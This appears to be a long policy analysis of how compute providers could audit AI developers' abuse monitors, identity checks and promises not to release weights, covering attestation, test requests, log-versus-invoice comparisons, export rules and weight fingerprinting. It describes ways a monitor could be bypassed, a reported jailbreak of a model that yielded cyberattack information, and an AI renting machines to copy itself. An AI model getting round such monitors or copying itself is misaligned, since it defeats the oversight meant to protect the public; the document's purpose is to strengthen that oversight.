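A provider that promises not to access customer content without consent, as Amazon does, will find it hard to investigate a customer that refuses. Google deals with this problem by asking for consent in advance. Customers must accept its Advanced AI Safety Addendum, last changed on 27 May 2026, to use any feature that Google designates as "Advanced AI". The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that Google's list includes Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5.

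A cloud company normally handles customer data on the customer's instructions, so under the addendum the customer instructs Google to copy its requests and the model's answers to storage outside the customer's account. Google may keep the copies for up to 60 days, during which automated tools can examine them and authorised staff can read them if necessary. The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" by the customer, and it overrides any conflicting terms in the rest of the contract.

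Google may use the data only to check that use is safe and complies with its policies and contracts. Its existing commitments about where it stores data and not training on it still apply. It must give 30 days' notice before designating a generally available feature as Advanced AI, and a customer can stop using such features at any time.

The addendum also requires a partner that sells Advanced AI to other companies to impose equivalent obligations on them and to give Google the right to enforce those obligations directly. A compute provider could copy this clause to extend its conditions to a developer's customers.

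Google's contract allows it to keep the data for 60 days, but Google Cloud's technical documentation gives a maximum of 30, so the actual retention period is unclear. According to the documentation, customers also can't encrypt these logs with their own keys.

All of this works because requests pass through Google's own systems. A company that only rents out machines could put the same clause in its contract, but it would have no requests to read.

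### What a rental provider can do

When a developer rents infrastructure, the gateway and the monitor belong to the developer. The provider's network carries the requests, but they are encrypted between the user and the gateway, so the provider can observe only addresses, timing and volume. The traffic would look almost exactly the same if the developer switched off its monitor. The provider therefore has to look for evidence of monitoring in the serving software, the developer's logs, its replies to test requests, and the work done by the chips.

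#### Serving software that requires the monitor

The developer could build its serving software so that the model does not answer unless the monitor is running, and use attestation to show that this software is loaded. An auditor would first have to confirm that the program running the model accepts requests only from the monitor and stops when the monitor stops. A key service would then give the decryption key for the weights only to machines that prove by attestation that they are running the approved version.

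The provider would also have to block internet connections to any machine that hasn't attested, which it can do alone because it owns the network. Together, these measures would leave outsiders only one way to reach the model on that provider's machines, without the provider having to read any requests.

The weakest part is the key that decrypts the weights. If the developer controls the key service or keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights, it can load them into other software. On the provider's machines, this would appear as busy chips that don't attest, which the developer could explain as training or research. The provider wouldn't see it if the developer used another provider's machines.

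Software that stops when the monitor stops also creates a commercial problem, because every fault in the monitor causes an outage. Developers will therefore want an emergency override, and anyone who can use it can bypass the monitor. An auditor could ask for each use to leave a signed record and a reason, as Anthropic does for staff access to its weights.

OpenAI engineers are working on related methods. In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation could support strong safety checks without routine human access to users' data, with guarantees that outsiders could audit. He lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Having to approve every update is awkward when abuse monitors change. Anthropic, for example, warns that its cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback and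 experience.

#### Test requests

A provider can open accounts with the developer like any other customer and send requests that the monitor should catch. This is cheap, needs no special hardware and works with any developer that sells access to the public.

A tester who sends a dangerous request and gets a refusal can't tell whether the monitor blocked the request or the model itself refused it. If the model refused it, the developer could have removed the monitor without changing the reply.

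Checking the developer's log avoids this problem. The tester sends harmless requests from ordinary-looking accounts and records the time and text of each. The developer then gives an auditor the monitor's log for that period before learning which requests were tests, since it could otherwise add them to the log. If a test request is missing from the log, either it bypassed the monitor or the log is incomplete.

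Suppose the developer's system sends 1% of requests around the monitor at random, perhaps because one overloaded server skips it. The chance that 300 test requests include at least one of these is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If all 300 test requests appear in the log, the provider can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses less than 1% of requests of this kind. Detecting rarer bypasses takes more tests, as with the challenges to recorded traffic.

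The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of missing the monitor. If the developer instead exempts a random 1% of accounts, 300 requests from one account amount to a single test, with a 1% chance of finding the bypass. Spreading the requests over 20 accounts raises that chance to only about 18%. If the developer reserves the bypass for customers it has chosen, or for its own staff, no number of requests from test accounts will reveal it.

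Deliberate exemptions are the more likely kind for a commercial developer, as the retention rules above illustrate. To test them, a provider would have to ask a few of the developer's large customers to send test requests from their own accounts. Those customers would have to keep the test secret from a supplier they depend on, and they might well decline.

#### Log samples and invoices

An auditor can examine the developer's monitoring directly by sampling log entries at random. The auditor checks that the monitor recorded a result for ordinary requests and, for flagged ones, whether anyone followed up, how quickly, and what happened to the account. Attestation and test requests cannot show whether anyone acts on flagged requests.

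Short retention makes the monitor harder to audit. If a developer deletes exchanges after 30 days and the auditor visits once a year, the auditor can read only about 8% of the year's traffic, and the developer knows which month that will be. The developer could keep the monitor's results for longer than the exchanges themselves. The auditor could then count the warnings over a whole year, but could check the monitor's assessments against the exchanges only for the last 30 days.

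An auditor who samples the log also can't detect requests that never reached it. Customers usually pay by the token, so the auditor can compare the total tokens on the developer's invoices with the total that the monitor processed. If the developer billed its customers for 600 billion tokens in a month and the monitor's log accounts for 480 billion, the missing 20% may belong to one large customer with a private arrangement, which the test requests would never have found. This comparison is probably the best evidence that a provider could get about favoured customers, since the developer has a strong motive to bill them correctly. It doesn't cover free services or the developer's own use of the model.

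#### Comparing chip use with declared traffic

The provider can make a rougher comparison by using its own records of chip use to estimate how many tokens the developer could have produced.

Take a developer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Suppose tests with the same model show that a fully busy chip produces 500 tokens a second, and that the chips were busy 60% of the time. The expected output is

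1,000 × 500 × 2,592,000 × 0.6 ≈ 780 billion tokens.

If the monitor's log accounts for only 500 billion tokens, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. It may have a good explanation, such as internal research, a second model, or users who sent very long documents, which take computing to process but produce few tokens in reply.

These innocent variations limit the method's precision. If the estimate could be wrong by 25% in either direction, the range runs from about 580 billion to 970 billion tokens. A total of 500 billion would fall outside that range, but a developer that sent 1% of its traffic around the monitor would hide only about 8 billion tokens, too few to detect when the margin of error is nearly 200 billion. The method is still the only one of these checks that can detect heavy internal use, which generates no invoices and which no outside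 tester can reach.

The provider could reduce the uncertainty by having the developer keep serving and research on separate machines. It would then compare only the serving machines' activity with the log, and check that the research machines sent little data to the internet. This works better for a developer with thousands of chips than for one that moves a few dozen between tasks from hour to hour.

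### How well monitors stop determined users

Evidence that every request passes through a monitor doesn't show that the monitor stops misuse. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, meaning they had found a way to bypass its safeguards through prompting. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the researchers apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks (CNAS, 2026).

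Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, so the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from the public entirely, and later restored access worldwide. The dispute was over how serious the bypass was, not whether Anthropic had a monitor. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. The case also shows that a compute provider's staff can test how well a safeguard works, since Amazon hosts Claude and employed some of the researchers.

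Criminals can also abuse monitored models. Anthropic (2026) reported in September on groups that had abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cases involved Fable. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger is attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer people, rather than AI finding new flaws in software. The cases show that Anthropic's monitoring eventually catches some abusers, but not what share, because nobody knows how many it missed.

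A high success rate on single requests can also be misleading. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of attempts by a skilled user, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the user's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the developer closes the account after five blocked attempts, the user's chance falls to about 23%, unless the user can open another account. Real attempts aren't independent, so a user who learns from each failure will do better than this, and one who repeats the same trick will do worse. A provider that asks for evidence of effectiveness should therefore ask what happens after a blocked request, as well as how many requests the monitor blocks.

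The result also depends on how strictly the developer sets the monitor, as Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 classifiers illustrates. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers are meant to block in all cases.
- High-risk uses that are also part of legitimate security work, such as breaking into a network to test it. Anthropic expects to block these until it can better identify trustworthy users.
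- Lower-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

A wider safety margin stops more attacks but also frustrates more legitimate customers. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A developer under commercial pressure could narrow the margin again without removing the monitor. To detect this, a compute provider would need to repeat the same tests over time, including some requests near the boundary, and check whether more of those requests get through.

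The groups also show that a condition has to specify which abuse the monitor looks for, because a contract that asks only for "an abuse monitor" leaves that choice to the developer. These classifiers, for instance, don't cover fraud without a technical attack, although other classifiers may cover some of it.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft, which covers only cybersecurity, and asked for criticism.

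The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The rating combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different attacks does the same technique work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
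- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is possible soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the rating would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the rating is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the rating depends on when the assessor makes it.

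A compute provider could write the scale into its contract. For example, it could require the developer to report every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher within two days and to restrict the model until the developer has a fix. If the two sides disagreed, they would at least be arguing about the same four questions, unlike the US government and Anthropic in June.

They would still have to agree on who does the rating. The developer knows most about the jailbreak but has the most to lose from a high score. Some of the judgements are also hard to settle, such as whether other widely available models could have done the same thing. The discoverability score can also quickly become outdated, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero even though someone else might find it the following week.

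The scale rates only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported. A developer that discouraged outside testing might have none to report, while Anthropic, which invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, would have a longer list. A provider comparing the two would need to know how many people had tried to break each monitor, how skilled they were and how long they had spent.

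## Identity checks on customers and their users

An identity check establishes who is using a model, while an abuse monitor examines their requests. A compute provider can check the identity of its own customer, the developer. It usually doesn't know the names of the developer's end users, who may number in the millions, so it can only check whether the developer knows who they are.

### Checking the developer

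Compute providers can check their customers much as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' rules to AI computing and lists what a provider might ask about, including the customer's legal identity, owners, finances, purpose and any later changes.

To establish legal identity, the customer supplies its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors. The provider compares these with government registers. A match shows that the company exists, but not that the person opening the account works there. A careful provider would therefore also contact the company through a phone number or address it found independently. Egan and Heim note that checking legal identity could also stop an AI system that tried to rent machines on its own to make copies of itself.

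The provider then asks who owns the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls at least 25% of a company, or who has substantial control over it. The provider would record each owner's full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number.

If five investors each hold 20% of a developer, none of them reaches the 25% share that counts as ownership, so the provider has to find out whether one has substantial control, perhaps through a right to appoint the directors. That right may appear only in a private agreement between the investors. A US Treasury rule was meant to make companies report their owners to the government from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Providers therefore depend heavily on what the customer discloses.

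Payment is easier to check because the provider sees it. A transfer from a bank account in the developer's own name is useful evidence of identity, since the bank has already checked the account holder. A prepaid card or a payment from an unrelated company calls for an explanation. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer whose funding is unclear might have to clarify it or lose access.

A customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. The provider can check whether a customer's order fits its stated purpose, but a customer that plans to serve a chatbot to fraudsters can order the same machines it would need for a legitimate one.

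The provider also has to repeat the checks, because owners change and governments add companies to sanctions lists. Egan and Heim propose that providers recheck a customer that buys more computing than its project should need, or uses it in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose. They also propose that providers keep records of rejected customers, which would help investigators if the same people later applied elsewhere.

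### Early proposals

In 2023, no law required American cloud companies to verify who was renting advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make these checks compulsory, but only above a threshold of total computing, roughly the amount used to train leading models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of developers would have reached that threshold, and all of them could have afforded to comply.

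They preferred controls on cloud access to controls on chip sales because a provider can cut off a rented machine at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. They also saw the checks as a way to enforce other rules. If the government made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, a provider could ask developers to confirm that they followed safe-development practices, including cybersecurity standards, before giving them access. This is close to a condition about misuse, but a developer's confirmation would only be a warranty unless somebody checked it.

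Egan and Heim deliberately left the serving of models out of their scheme, and they accepted that it would miss smaller models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. They judged that checking everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

The history of banking rules suggests that requiring identity checks may not be enough to make providers do them well. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to evade it. A cloud company that sets its own condition has a similar incentive to be lax, because it loses revenue when it turns customers away. Strict checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial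 institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, however little computing the customers bought. The companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Separately, they would have had to report any foreign customer whose work could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.

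Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, a provider would have had to check every customer to find out which were foreign. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then.

California's legislature passed a narrower version in August 2024 as part of a bill on AI safety, SB 1047. It applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

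- record the customer's identity, contact details, and means and source of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

A customer would have repeated the first two steps each time it returned for more computing on that scale. The operator would have had to keep compliance records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The cluster duties had the same limitation, and they did not require the operator to do anything about the people who would use the finished model.

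### The US rule of November 2026

The United States introduced a binding rule on remote computing in November 2026, through its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, had for years limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as operators built data centres there to supply computing to China. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

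The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

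#### The threshold

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

A data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100, since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96. The table gives the National Law Review's estimates for several Nvidia products.

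| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below it. But BIS counts sites that share work as a single system, even if they are linked only by digital connections. Three such sites that each rented 300 H100s to Chinese companies would together provide about 14.2 million TPP, so they would need a licence for further chips.

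The limit is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let exporters send a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it, and the new rule formally repeals it.

#### Intermediaries and later changes

*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the limit on restricted companies also covers computing rented by an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or supplies them to it. Suppose a Singaporean firm with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The firm passes an ownership check, but the data centre may still need a licence because of the client.

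The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre later starts supplying restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

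The National Law Review points out that the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese-owned company from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia.

#### Records and refusals

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone based in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight interprets this as broader than checking where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because it covers control as well as ownership.

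If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Export law already defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. The presumption goes further, because a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking. A data centre that cites its customers' confidentiality may have a good reason, but the supplier would still have to get the answer another way or apply for a licence.

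A private condition of service could use the same presumption. A chip vendor might require a developer to report every site where it serves its model, and treat a refusal as a breach. The developer would then have a reason to answer, but could still answer falsely. According to its published summaries, the November rule relies on information from the data centre, which relies on documents from its customers.

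Some earlier controls made the chip buyer responsible for identity checks. A rule on licences for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

#### Transition and status

A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies above the limit has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS decides applications under the new rule case by case. Companies can comment on the rule until mid-January, and BIS could revise it afterwards, but it applies in the meantime. On 1 December, law firms were still describing it as in force.

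The new rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also notes that the new rule doesn't define "remote access" or identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift.

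BIS also claims that part of this policy is not new. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets a 2023 rule as already covering chips for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing, and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that guidance from May 2026 had confirmed that the older rule depended on headquarters and parent companies rather than a recipient's location. But it was much less clear that the rule covered renting out computing.

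### Headquarters and conduct

The November rule tests a customer's corporate ties, and for most customers it doesn't matter what they do with the chips. If a company headquartered in Beijing wanted to rent 800 H100s in Norway for weather forecasting, it would count towards the limit and take the data centre over it. But the rule wouldn't stop a criminal group from setting up a company in Prague and renting 50 H100s to run an open-weight model that helps it plan break-ins, because the group has no link to a restricted country and is far below the limit.

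Fifty chips are more than enough for misuse. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the speed assumed in the earlier example, they would produce about 2.2 billion tokens a day. A threshold of this kind suits a government that wants to limit how much computing power a rival country can gather, but it would miss most people who want a model's help with an attack.

The rule does consider purpose in one narrow case. It exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. As with any declared purpose, a data centre can check the customer's description and contract, but it would need evidence about the software to confirm that the chips run only recommender systems.

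Suppliers may still find customer-check records useful for a misuse condition. A supplier that already asks a data centre for these records could also ask whether the customers serve AI models to the public, which models they serve, and who monitors them. The existing process would provide corporate details, but the supplier would have to find its own way to verify the other answers.

### Resellers

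A reseller buys computing in bulk and rents it to its own customers. The provider may have checked the reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the people using the machines. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate such resellers where relevant.

The law firm Katten (2026) warns that an opaque reseller or broker can trigger the November rule even when the data centre is in an allied country. It advises data centres to screen their customers' owners, ask what the computing is for, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate a contract. A provider could extend these terms to misuse by requiring each reseller to identify its customers and pass the same safeguard conditions on to them.

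A compute provider can partly check a reseller's customer list against its own meter readings. If it supplied the reseller with 5 million chip-hours in a month and the list accounts for 4.2 million, the remaining 800,000 equal about 1,100 chips running all month. Those hours might be idle capacity or the reseller's own work, but the provider can ask the reseller to account for them. The comparison won't expose a false name on the list, since the hours would still add up.

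The same problem arises with access to models. A software company may build a developer's model into its own product and sell it to thousands of people, all of whom reach the model through the company's one account. The developer has verified the company and may see the text of each request, but it won't know who wrote it unless the company passes on an identifier. An auditor could ask the developer how many of its accounts serve other people, and whether its contracts require those companies to identify and remove abusive users.

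### Checking end users

Developers usually ask ordinary users for little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They ask for more when a model or feature is more dangerous.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API access to some of its advanced models. A member of the organisation submits a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, because someone who loses an account needs another person's document to replace it quickly.

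Vetted access gives approved users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because criminals and hired testers may send identical requests. In February 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals verify their identity and then face fewer restrictions on defensive work.

A developer can check an applicant's identity, employer and past work. For a specific security test, it could also ask for the network owner's written authorisation. But approval covers a person or team, not each request they make. An approved tester might target a network they aren't authorised to test, so the developer still needs to monitor approved users, perhaps under different rules.

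### What a provider can audit

A compute provider can't repeat a developer's identity checks without collecting identity documents from people it has no contract with. It can instead ask an auditor to examine the developer's procedures and a sample of its files.

Suppose a developer has approved 4,000 accounts for less restricted cybersecurity work. The auditor picks 60 at random and checks each file for the result of the identity check, evidence of the applicant's work, the name of the employee who approved the account and the date of the last review. If all 60 files are in order, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the files are defective.

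This sample can't include an account that has the extra capabilities but no file. To find one, the auditor has to pick accounts from the serving system's log of requests handled under the looser rules, then ask for each account's file. Only this second sample would turn up access that an engineer switched on for a friend, or that a salesperson promised to a large client before the paperwork was done.

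The auditor should also examine refusals. A developer that approved 4,000 of 4,100 applications may have had very good applicants, or it may have approved almost anyone who filled in the form. To find out, the auditor could submit some applications with invented employers or forged authorisations, if the developer's management agreed and didn't tell the staff who review them. If the auditor submitted ten and all were approved, it would learn more about the process than it could from the written policy.

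### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. The order required a kind of check that developers don't normally make, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

The details a developer usually has don't show a user's nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise. A payment card shows which country's bank issued it, and a company's registration shows where it was founded. An Indian engineer working for an American company in Texas looks American on all of them, while an American student in Berlin looks German. For business customers, the developer would have to rely on employers to sort their staff by nationality and keep some of them off a tool that their colleagues use.

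A check at that scale takes time even when most of it is automatic. Suppose five million people use a model, and software can settle 97% of cases from a photographed passport. Staff would have to examine the other 150,000. At ten minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about three weeks' work for 200 trained reviewers. The order covered all foreign nationals, but some would still get through with borrowed or forged documents.

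The episode is better evidence of how quickly a developer can check its users' nationality than of whether it can do so at all. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already been able to sort its users by nationality, so its decision to disable both models suggests that it couldn't sort them reliably at short notice. With several months to prepare, it might have collected the documents, though it would have lost customers who refused. Anthropic may also have had commercial or legal reasons for treating everyone alike.

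Compliance with the November rule is easier to check because a data centre rents large clusters to a limited number of companies, and their corporate records usually identify a headquarters. A compute provider that wanted to restrict who uses a developer's model would have a much better chance of verifying a condition about organisations than one about each user's nationality.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

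An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. Anthropic has reported misuse through stolen business logins. Software often connects to a model with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key from an employee's files gets the account's access, including any special approval.

Vetting can make account theft worse, because an account with fewer restrictions is worth more to a thief. An approved user could also rent out the account. A developer can reduce these risks by requiring a physical security key to log in, limiting approved access to registered devices, and repeating the identity check when activity on an account suddenly changes. A provider's auditor can check how many approved accounts have these protections, and how long the developer took to notice past thefts and close the stolen accounts.

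Compute accounts have the same weakness. Someone who steals an established company's login can rent chips in its name, and the provider's records will show a customer that passed every check years ago. The provider can watch for sudden changes in location or spending, and the real customer will also alert it by objecting to the bill.

### Privacy and excluded users

Identity checks create sensitive records, and a developer that keeps copies of a million passports gives thieves another reason to break in. It can lower the risk by having a specialist company examine each document and keeping only the result, the date and a reference number. The auditor then has less evidence to examine and must rely partly on the specialist's own audit. Keeping the documents lets the auditor recheck them, but puts the people they belong to at greater risk.

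Egan and Heim argue that their scheme would preserve customers' privacy because providers wouldn't get access to code or data, and because companies already give most of the required details to their banks. This argument is convincing for a large developer, but less so for an individual who wants to ask a model about a medical problem or a political subject and may reasonably not want a company to link those questions to a passport.

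Strict checks also exclude people with legitimate purposes. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small firm may come from a country whose company register isn't online. Some people live in places from which a developer accepts no documents. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include directors or senior managers currently affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern". A start-up in Toronto would match that description if its chief scientist held a visiting post at a Chinese university, regardless of what the company was building.

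A developer could accept other evidence, such as published research or references from organisations whose systems the applicant has tested, and let people appeal to a human reviewer. It could also allow low-risk uses without an identity document. A compute provider that requires strict vetting could ask the developer how many applicants it refused, which countries they came from and how many won an appeal. If a third of the applicants from one country were refused and almost none from another were, the developer might be using nationality as a substitute for evidence about the person.

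## Promises not to release model weights

Unlike abuse monitors and identity checks, a kept promise not to release model weights leaves no records that an auditor can examine. An auditor can confirm that the developer hasn't published the weights so far, but not that it won't publish them later.

The developer holds the weights and may publish them unless a contract or law forbids it. Controls against theft do little to prevent this, because they block unauthorized copying and the company's own managers would be authorizing the release. Published weights also cannot be recalled, whereas a developer that switches off its monitor can switch it back on.

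### What counts as a release

A full public release is the clearest breach and the easiest to detect, since a developer publishes a model so that people will find it. But the provider will probably learn about it only when the public does, which is too late to prevent it.

A developer may also license copies of the model to partners, such as a hospital group that wants to run it on its own machines. Few people would call this publication, but each partner's staff can then copy the weights. A contract could ban this licensing or require each partner to also promise not to release the weights.

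The developer might instead publish a derived model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so publishing a fine-tuned version is nearly the same as publishing the original. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original's answers. The new model may have many of the original's abilities but none of its weights, so a promise not to release "the weights" probably wouldn't cover it.

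Finally, the developer might release the weights after the contract ends. The promise can be written to outlast the contract, but once it ends the provider can no longer cut off the developer's access to its machines or check new records. If the developer goes bankrupt, its weights may be among the most valuable assets its creditors can sell.

### The leak from a Mistral customer

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only through an interface. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked Miqu. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2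 to start working with a few selected customers. Hobbyists then built new models from the leaked copy.

On this account, Mistral didn't publish the model. The leak came from a company that probably had no contract with Mistral's compute provider, so limits on the provider's own machines would not have prevented it. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise the copy, but only after the copy was public.

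### Keeping the weights on approved machines

A cloud company can stop bulk exports from its own machines, for example with the outbound traffic limits that slow down theft. A dishonest developer can get around these limits more easily than a thief can. It can ask to export the weights for a backup, or to serve the model from a second cloud company, and then publish the copy from there. If the developer trained the model elsewhere, it already has another copy.

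Encryption could extend the provider's control to other sites, because a key service can give the decryption key only to approved hardware. For a promise not to release weights, the provider or a third party would have to control the keys, since a developer that held them could decrypt and publish the weights. Alternatively, the developer and the provider could each hold one of two keys, both of which are needed to decrypt the weights.

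This arrangement would have to start on the first day of training. While a model trains, its weights sit in the memory of machines that run the developer's software, and that software could save an unencrypted copy. An auditor would therefore have to check the training software too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes guarantee processors that would avoid some of this work, but no vendor sells chips that have them.

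Even perfect control of the keys wouldn't prevent distillation, because a model has to output answers to be useful, and the developer can train another model on them. The developer also couldn't change suppliers without the provider's consent, and a large developer would probably refuse those terms.

### Searching for published copies

A provider can search public sites for files that match the developer's weights. The simplest way is to compare hashes, but *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that this fails if the weights have been changed at all. Miqu was a compressed copy, so its hash wouldn't have matched the original's.

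Uploaders' descriptions of their models are not much help either. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. Their tool compares the weights themselves. It reads blocks of numbers from fixed positions in a model's files, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. It also recognises compressed copies. A compressed Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

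Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose makers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. That is a good result for a small test, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8% would still make no errors in 107 independent comparisons about 5% of the time. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. If a provider scanned them all, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 2,900. The provider could first exclude models of the wrong size, but that would also exclude a model whose developer had removed a few layers.

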